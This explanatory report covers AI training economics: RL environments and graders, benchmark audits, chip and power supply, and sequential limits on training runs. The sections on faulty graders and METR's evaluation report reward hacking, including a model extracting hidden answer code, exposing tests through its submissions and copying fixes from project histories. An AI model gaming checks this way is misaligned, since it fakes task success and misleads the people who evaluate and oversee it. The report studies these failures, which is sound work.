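The task is a written instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw sales records. The model's tools are the actions the environment allows, which here are clicking on cells, typing and running formulas. At the start of an attempt, the model receives the instruction and a description of the screen, and chooses an action. The spreadsheet program carries out the action and returns the new state of the screen, and the model chooses again until it submits a table. The grader then compares this table with a reference solution and returns a reward, in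 the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 produce the right table, so the average reward is 0.25. The training software subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which leaves +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Training then makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2 to 3% of the time. Even at a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop that task, so better models need new, harder ones.

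### What tasks and demonstrations cost

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, and laboratories have their own teams. Companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data have also entered the market. Mercor, one of the largest, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It has since bought Deeptune, which builds environments, as Riley (2026) reported in July in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

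In fields such as medicine, where no program can check an answer, experts also write the grading rules. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes doctors at Mercor who agree on a rubric with colleagues and score a model's answers against it. Recruiters now advertise for lawyers as well, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). For web tasks, developers buy working copies of websites, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

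| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An hour of a video editor's time | up to $45 | Mint |
| An hour of a former banker's time | $150 | El Chmouri |
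| An hour of a dermatologist's time | up to $250 | Mint |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 | PYMNTS |

The computing power used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task for one training run and $2,400 for five. They conclude that saving on tasks is a false economy, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. They also sell such tasks, and the 500,000 tokens were their projection for a year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they were seeing at the time, five runs would cost $480, which is still more than the price of the cheapest tasks.

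Quality control seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Their interviewees complained more about quality control. Suppliers can find experts, but they struggle to manage them, check their tasks and make sure they aren't having a chatbot do the work. Mercor requires its contractors to install tracking software partly for this reason, and Mint reports that the company has caught some of them using AI to review AI.

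### Does a skill learned in one environment carry over?

If practice with spreadsheets also made a model better at contracts and laboratory planning, a developer could cover most office work with a modest number of environments; otherwise, each kind of work would need its own. Forethought thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over only to a fairly limited extent. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities. These are opinions from people close to the work, not measurements, and a founder who sells environments benefits if every skill needs a new one.

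Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster among models with reasoning training, which is some indirect evidence that skills do carry over between tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code came first, so part of the rise may come from skills learned there. But developers could also have trained on tasks much like the ones in the index, and the average can't separate the two explanations.

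A learning method can work in a new field even when a learned skill does not. Forethought's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same training method masters both games. So a better method could reduce the number of examples needed in every field, including fields its inventors never tested.

Current training methods need far more examples than people do. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3 billion tokens in 50 years. The main pre-training run for the larger Olmo 3 model used about 1,800 times as many. The comparison is rough, since people also learn by watching and doing, and no person knows as many subjects as a language model. Models learn more efficiently from material in the prompt. They can often follow an unfamiliar procedure after a few examples, without any change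 to their parameters. Forethought considers this kind of learning much more sample-efficient than training, though still weak in important ways. Where it works, a company could make up for missing training data by putting its own instructions in the prompt.

### How a faulty grader misdirects training

A grader is a piece of code or a set of written rules, and its author can make mistakes. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in February of any year. Most years divisible by 100 are not leap years, including 1900, when February had 28 days. The grader's author has forgotten this exception and expects 29 for that year.

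Out of 16 attempts, 12 follow the full calendar rule and fail, while the other 4 treat every fourth year as a leap year and pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each wrong program gets +0.75 and each correct one gets −0.25. If every update raises the odds of the wrong rule by a fifth, its share of attempts grows from 25% to 67% after ten updates and 93% after twenty. Once all 16 attempts in a group use the wrong rule, they all score the same, so this task can no longer correct the model, though other tasks with correct tests may. The damage therefore depends on how often similar mistakes occur across the whole collection of tasks.

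OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real test with a related fault. The task was to make a diagram tool use the notes in a program that state what kind of value each variable holds. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the task description. A program that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. This test belongs to a benchmark. If it were used in training, either every attempt would fail and waste the compute, or the only reward would go to an attempt in which the model happened to reproduce the name from public code it had seen.

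A test can also be too loose. Suppose a function should add up an invoice, and the test checks only one invoice, whose total is 90. A program that always returns 90 would pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task.

Shortcuts can spread through training because they pass the grader more often than genuine attempts do. Suppose that on a set of hard tasks, genuine attempts pass 20% of the time and shortcuts pass 95%, and the model initially takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts. The average reward is about 0.24. A shortcut earns 0.71 more than this on average and a genuine attempt 0.04 less, so training favours shortcuts even though some genuine attempts succeed. As shortcuts take over, the share of attempts that really solve the task falls from 19% towards zero, but the pass rate rises from 24% towards 95%, so a developer who watched only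 the pass rate would think the run was going very well.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Models have searched the web for a published solution, or opened a later version of a software project that already contains the fix. Blocking these shortcuts takes many rounds of testing and often requires additional checks, each of which could reject a correct program.

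Random errors do less harm than these systematic ones. If a grader misjudges a random 10% of attempts, correct programs receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.8 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

### What audits of benchmarks found

A benchmark also consists of tasks and graders, but developers don't use its scores to update the model's parameters. If a grader is faulty, it misleads the people who use the scores. They can correct the grader and score the same answers again, whereas a model that has learned from faulty rewards needs more training. Benchmark errors can still affect training indirectly, because developers use benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep. OpenAI also bases safety decisions on them.

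Three audits in 2026 found large numbers of faults:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | What the reviewers examined | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 tasks that an older model did not solve consistently | at least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | all tasks by automatic filter, then 286 suspicious ones in depth | about 30% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | 350 | the whole set | 42% of the 350 |

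SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source software projects, with tests to check each fix. OpenAI's reviewers chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. They are not a random sample, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct program need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for functions the description didn't ask for. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, so such flaws are easy to miss.

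The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If all the others are sound, a model could reach about 84% without guessing or remembering the tests' hidden requirements, and the best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. A slowdown near the top may therefore not mean that models had stopped improving. Models also scored higher because they remembered some tasks. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

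OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents, with a final human check, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers separately found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any faults there.

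The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, about 587 tasks. Even if they solved every sound task, at least 56 of those passes were on tasks that the agents counted as broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Loose tests explain some of these passes, and were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Copying is another explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

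Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports second-hand that the coding company Cursor found one model copying the repair in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor closed off the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If those figures are right, copying inflated the score, but the model could have solved most of the copied tasks without it.

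In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems developed with funding from OpenAI, the faults were in the problems and answer keys rather than in software tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* recorded 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

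Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed much the same. To see how this can happen, suppose two models always fail the 30% of problems that are faulty, and that one solves 60% of the sound problems and the other 90%. Their scores will be 42% and 63%. The better model still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, and neither score can exceed 70%.

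### When the answer depends on how cheating is scored

Rankings would not have helped METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures task length in hours of skilled human work and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it revealed the tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

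| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which makes the interval so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Loose graders in training could have encouraged the cheating, but METR's results don't establish the cause. METR notes that the wording of its own instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

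METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

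## What slows the growth of computing power?

Most ways around a shortage of data, such as ensembles and reinforcement learning, use more computing power. Developers can buy more of it only as fast as manufacturers make chips and builders provide data centers with enough electricity to run them.

Because chips differ in speed, researchers count capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave these figures:

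| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | growing 2.5 times a year (about 6 times in 2023) |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time | growing 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | growing 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre | about 2.1 years |
| Largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |

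Better chips account for less than half of the growth in supply. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier, 2.5-fold annual growth requires buyers to spend about 1.7 times as much each year. If their spending levelled off, the capacity sold would grow by only 49% a year.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The latest sales look more like an acceleration. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year earlier, although this includes networking equipment as well as AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents. The world total in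 January was a little over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### From wafer to working chip

The total number of AI chips depends on a few factories, while export controls affect which countries can buy them. The first step in making a chip is to print circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and in 2026 nearly all of these customers' AI chips moved to the same production process, called N3.

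According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis expected demand to push use of TSMC's N3 process above 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. It forecast that AI would take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, and that the shortage would last at least two years. TSMC has to build and equip new cleanrooms before it can make more wafers, and it started late. The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

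Customers can't easily switch from TSMC to another chipmaker. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at the 3nm process, and customers settle most chip designs one to three years before production (UDN, *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*). TSMC could ease the shortage somewhat by diverting wafers from smartphones. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for phones would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but TSMC can divert those wafers only once.

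A processor needs fast memory beside it to be useful for large models. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts processors and stacks of memory chips on a shared, densely wired silicon base. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023. TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity for 2026 by the middle of the year, according to *Sold Out*, from the newsletter AI Central.

Estimates of how fast packaging capacity will grow differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry figures of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, which would more than double capacity. In the report summarised by UDN, TrendForce expected an increase of just over 60% and only a slight easing of the shortage. With the larger increase, each packaged wafer would need to carry about 1.2 times as much computing power for supply to keep growing 2.5 times a year. With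 the smaller increase, each would need to carry nearly 1.6 times as much, which is difficult because more powerful chips also tend to need larger packages.

The expansion depends on packaging and chipmaking equipment, which suppliers now take up to eight months to deliver, compared with three to six before, Tom's Hardware reports. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned for. Each generation of chips also takes longer to test, so the same machines test fewer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could take seven times as long.

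Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for a Taiwanese packaging company to expand and ease the bottleneck in chip packaging, according to an anonymous industry executive cited in The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*.

Memory may now be the main bottleneck in the supply chain for AI chips. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. The Decoder reports that the next generation could take nearly four times as much. A manufacturer that switches a production line to high-bandwidth memory produces less memory overall, which raises prices for phones and computers.

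Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that memory was tight across the industry. AMD and its suppliers used to plan one or two years ahead and now plan three to five, the investor newsletter Money Morning reports in *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026). Long contracts suggest that the companies closest to the supply chain expect memory to stay scarce for years, but they don't prove a physical shortage, because a large buyer may also sign them to get ahead of its rivals.

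### Electricity and buildings

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose roughly 9.5 times, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power rose about 17 times, which is about a third more computing per watt each year. If the rest of the industry improved at the same rate, each year's new chips would still need nearly twice as much electricity as those of the year before.

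Power plants take longer to build than most data centres. The largest in the United States, those with 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have historically taken two to six years, according to a 2025 Epoch AI essay. A data centre that draws on existing plants needs a grid connection, which may require network upgrades first. On 18 June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The order confirms that grid access is a problem, but it doesn't show how much capacity the problem is holding back.

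Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres require and to use less power when demand peaks. It is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. Even when Anthropic pays for an upgrade, the utility still has to build it. Using less power at peak times could help sooner, because a grid needs enough power plants and lines to meet demand in its busiest hours.

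So far, these obstacles have not kept individual sites from growing. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the record was 100,000 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of what Colossus 2 has now. But the next known increase falls short of this trend. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million if the trend continued. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the growth of single data centres will slow.

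### Paying for capacity in advance

The large cloud companies are running out of spare cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building.

Anthropic's share offering in November shows that investors will still provide very large sums. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Including a private placement, the deal totalled $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and it took place while shares in chipmakers and cloud companies were under pressure.

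Even so, this is only about an eighth of the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Most of the money will have to come from customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $46 billion in the second quarter to $81 billion by the end of October, so one more strong half-year could close the gap. If revenue stalled, the company would struggle to cut costs because it can't cancel most of the contracts.

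Anthropic warned investors that several of its computing providers depend on loans to buy chips and build capacity, and might deliver late or not at all if credit became scarce or expensive. A credit shortage could therefore delay even a developer that has plenty of money.

### Does every tenfold increase take longer?

In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would slow down because larger projects take longer. The essay concerns lead time, which runs from planning a project to using the resulting model. At each level of investment, a different obstacle determines it:

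| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
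| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The first and last rows are four tenfold steps apart, and the lead time rises by four to five years between them, or about a year per step. (Near the end of the essay, Epoch AI gives eight months.) Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase would earn, so they prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and wait until the resulting product is on sale before deciding on the next. Longer lead times therefore slow growth by delaying each new investment.

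OpenAI had computing equipment worth about $15 billion at the time, and this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. If the extra lead time counted only once, the delay would be under two years rather than five, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases.

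Epoch AI itself gives a counterexample. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years. This shows that a determined company can greatly shorten construction, but it doesn't show the same for the last rows of the table, since the chips for Colossus came from existing factories.

The forecast slowdown in spending growth has not happened so far in 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That increase exceeds the 2.2-fold growth that was forecast to slow. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on computing as in the same period of 2025. Meta's Hyperion also seems to be ahead of the 2025 essay's forecast of late 2029 or 2030.

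AMD's longer planning shows that lead times have grown, much as Epoch AI expected. But developers have not waited for one round of investment to pay off before starting the next. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, and it has since signed about $245 billion more. One reason may be that sales of existing models already give investors the signal they were expected to wait for. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier.

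A single year is a weak test of the argument, because the money spent in 2026 went mostly to data centres and upgrades of existing factories. The argument predicts the longest delays at the next level, where growth requires new factories. The stepwise caution that Epoch AI described also persists. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

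### How a developer divides its chips

A developer uses the same pool of chips to train new models, run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and about half to serve users.

Most of the research half doesn't go to the models that users eventually see. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. They took the research spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents the companies published before selling shares, and estimated the cost of each final run, meaning the one that produced a released model, from its training compute:

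cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation) × price of chip time

Beam's pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 3.7 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $7 million.

| Developer | Research and development spending on computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
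| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. They are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments usually have lower utilisation.

The rest of the research budget goes to trial runs, synthetic data and models that are never released. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has explained that a developer wants to be sure its method is right before committing to a long, expensive run. A failed small experiment costs far less than a failed run that occupies most of a data centre for months.

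Anthropic puts even more of its computing into research than OpenAI did in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. The company says customers want more computing than it has. Each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so it gave up a lot of immediate income to keep its researchers supplied. An extra dollar spent on serving customers might have brought in less than that average, but probably still more than a dollar.

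Other companies have also had to ration computing power. In March, Google told Meta it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for running Google's Gemini models, AI Central reports. Google itself pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the older chips in their study. Newer chips are several times as fast, so scarcity explains only part of the difference.

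Because companies divide their chips this way, the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of how much computing a company puts into its models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI had found that additional reinforcement learning was more effective than a larger pre-training run. Scaling up the reinforcement learning for a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. But OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more computing than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

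Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train it or any other closed frontier model from 2026. So nobody outside the companies can check whether the largest training runs are still growing fivefold a year.

### How long can training runs outgrow the supply of chips?

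Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips. A year later, the largest run is 5 times as large and the chip supply is 2.5 times as large, so the run's share is 2%. At these rates, the share doubles every year and reaches 100% after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years.

The starting point is realistic. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it took three months at 40% utilisation, it needed about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's stock in January 2026.

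The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay the same. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4 to 6 times a year, and at 4 times the share would take nearly ten years to reach 100%. The calculation also assumes that the total stock of chips grows at the same rate as chip sales, which seems reasonable, since Epoch AI found that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year. Finally, it assumes that the length and utilisation of training runs stay constant. A developer could halve the number of chips it needs by training for six months instead of three, but that would delay the limit by only one year.

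In practice the limit would come sooner, because no developer has all the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's stock. If its share stayed at 12%, a run that began at 1% of the world's stock would use the company's whole fleet in about three and a half years, leaving nothing for experiments or users.

OpenAI has avoided this squeeze because its fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a run that grows fivefold each year increases its share of the fleet by only a quarter each year. But a company can't keep quadrupling its chips every year while the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold. At those rates, OpenAI would have every AI chip in the world in about four and a half years. Long before that, either chip production would have to speed up or the largest runs would have to grow more slowly. If a developer's share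 of the world's chips and the share it gives to its largest run both stopped rising, that run could still grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as supply.

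## Why does adding chips not remove the waiting?

A developer who owned every AI chip in the world would still have to wait for results, because chips speed up only the work that they can do side by side. A step that needs the result of another step has to come after it. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, turns this into a formula. If a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and n chips divide the rest evenly, then

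speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a job takes one chip 100 hours, and 5 of those hours go to steps that must run one after another, ten chips can finish it in 14.5 hours and a hundred in just under 6. A thousand chips take 5.1 hours, so the last 900 save only 51 minutes. The job will take at least 5 hours however many chips are added.

An AI developer's wait therefore depends on how many steps the longest chain contains and how long each takes. Pre-training, answering a question and reinforcement learning all contain such chains. So does AI research, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

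### The shortest possible pre-training run

Pre-training contains a chain within a chain. The updates have to run one after another, as they did for Olmo 3. Within each update, the network processes every token in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the layer before it put out. The backward pass goes through the same layers in the opposite order. However many chips a developer has, a run takes at least

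minimum time = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × time per layer, forward and back

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) put numbers into this formula in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. In their simplified network, each layer performs two matrix multiplications in a row on the way forward and two on the way back. They found that a multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it was, because starting it takes time. They allowed 9 microseconds per multiplication to include the exchange of results between chips. The four multiplications in each layer therefore take 36 microseconds, so a network with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds for each update.

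Current training runs take far longer than this minimum. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 45 days for roughly 690,000 updates, or nearly 6 seconds per update. Almost all of that time went on arithmetic and moving data, and more chips could have shared that work.

The minimum time per update starts to matter in a run with far more updates. A three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each. With 4 million tokens in a batch, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, the run can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount of text for a network with 430 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that three-month runs much above 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible with H100-type hardware, even for a developer who accepts very low utilisation.

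This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If each step took half as long, the run could process twice as many tokens and train a network twice as large, so the limit would rise fourfold. Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers would have the same effect. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

The formula limits the number of tokens, so the limit on compute depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. The 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens are 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web, so a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule would run out of new text before reaching this limit. But Reflection AI trained Beam on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the same number of tokens would train a network with only 8.6 trillion active parameters, and the compute limit would fall to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP,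 only about twice the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

### Why developers can't simply use larger batches

Up to a point, a batch ten times as large needs only a tenth of the updates. The training software computes a correction to the parameters from each token in a batch, then averages the corrections. This average is noisy in a small batch, so more tokens make it noticeably better, but in a very large batch it is already accurate and another million tokens hardly change it. The size at which the benefit starts to fade is called the critical batch size.

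Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from McCandlish and colleagues (2018):

improvement per update = largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

If the critical size is 4 million tokens, a batch of that size gives half the largest possible improvement per update, and a batch of 40 million gives 91% of it. Switching to the larger batch reduces the number of sequential updates by 45% but takes 5.5 times as many tokens, so the run uses more compute and text.

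The critical size grows as a network improves. Early in training, almost any sample of text shows what the network gets wrong. Later, the remaining errors are subtle, and it takes many examples to tell a real pattern from chance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this argument to derive that the critical size should grow with the sixth root of training compute. A 2024 study by the Chinese developer DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root. If compute increases a thousandfold, batches become about 3 times as large under the sixth root and about 10 times as large under the cube root.

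DeepSeek has since used far larger batches than the 4 million tokens assumed in 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model trained on 45 trillion tokens, with batches of 100.6 million tokens throughout. The limit on compute depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Using DeepSeek's numbers therefore raises the calculated limit about 4,000-fold.

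Relying on that would be rash. DeepSeek may have accepted less progress per token to keep more chips busy, and by the argument above, a batch this large should be especially wasteful early in a run. The run also used only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Much larger networks may need more layers. The models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had nearly twice as many layers when they had ten times as many parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on whether a wider network with fewer layers would perform as well. Still, DeepSeek's run suggests that 4 million tokens was a cautious assumption.

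### When chips wait for data

Adding chips becomes inefficient well before a run reaches the minimum time. Each chip gets a smaller piece of the work, and smaller pieces require more data movement per calculation. To multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each, a chip performs about n³ multiplications but moves about 3n² numbers. If n halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth, but the data movement falls only to a quarter.

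An H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with its addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. If each number takes up one byte, the tables it multiplies must have about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy. The links between servers are much slower than a chip's own memory, so work shared between servers must be split into even larger pieces.

Putting different layers on different chips causes another kind of waiting. Chips that hold later layers sit idle until the chips with earlier layers pass on their first results. Developers therefore cut each batch into smaller "microbatches" and feed them in one after another, so that several groups of chips can work at once. With 8 groups of chips and 8 microbatches, each group sits idle for 7 steps out of 15. With 56 microbatches, it sits idle for 7 out of 63, but splitting the work into smaller pieces requires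 more data movement. Newer schedules can fill the gaps with calculations that no other group is waiting for.

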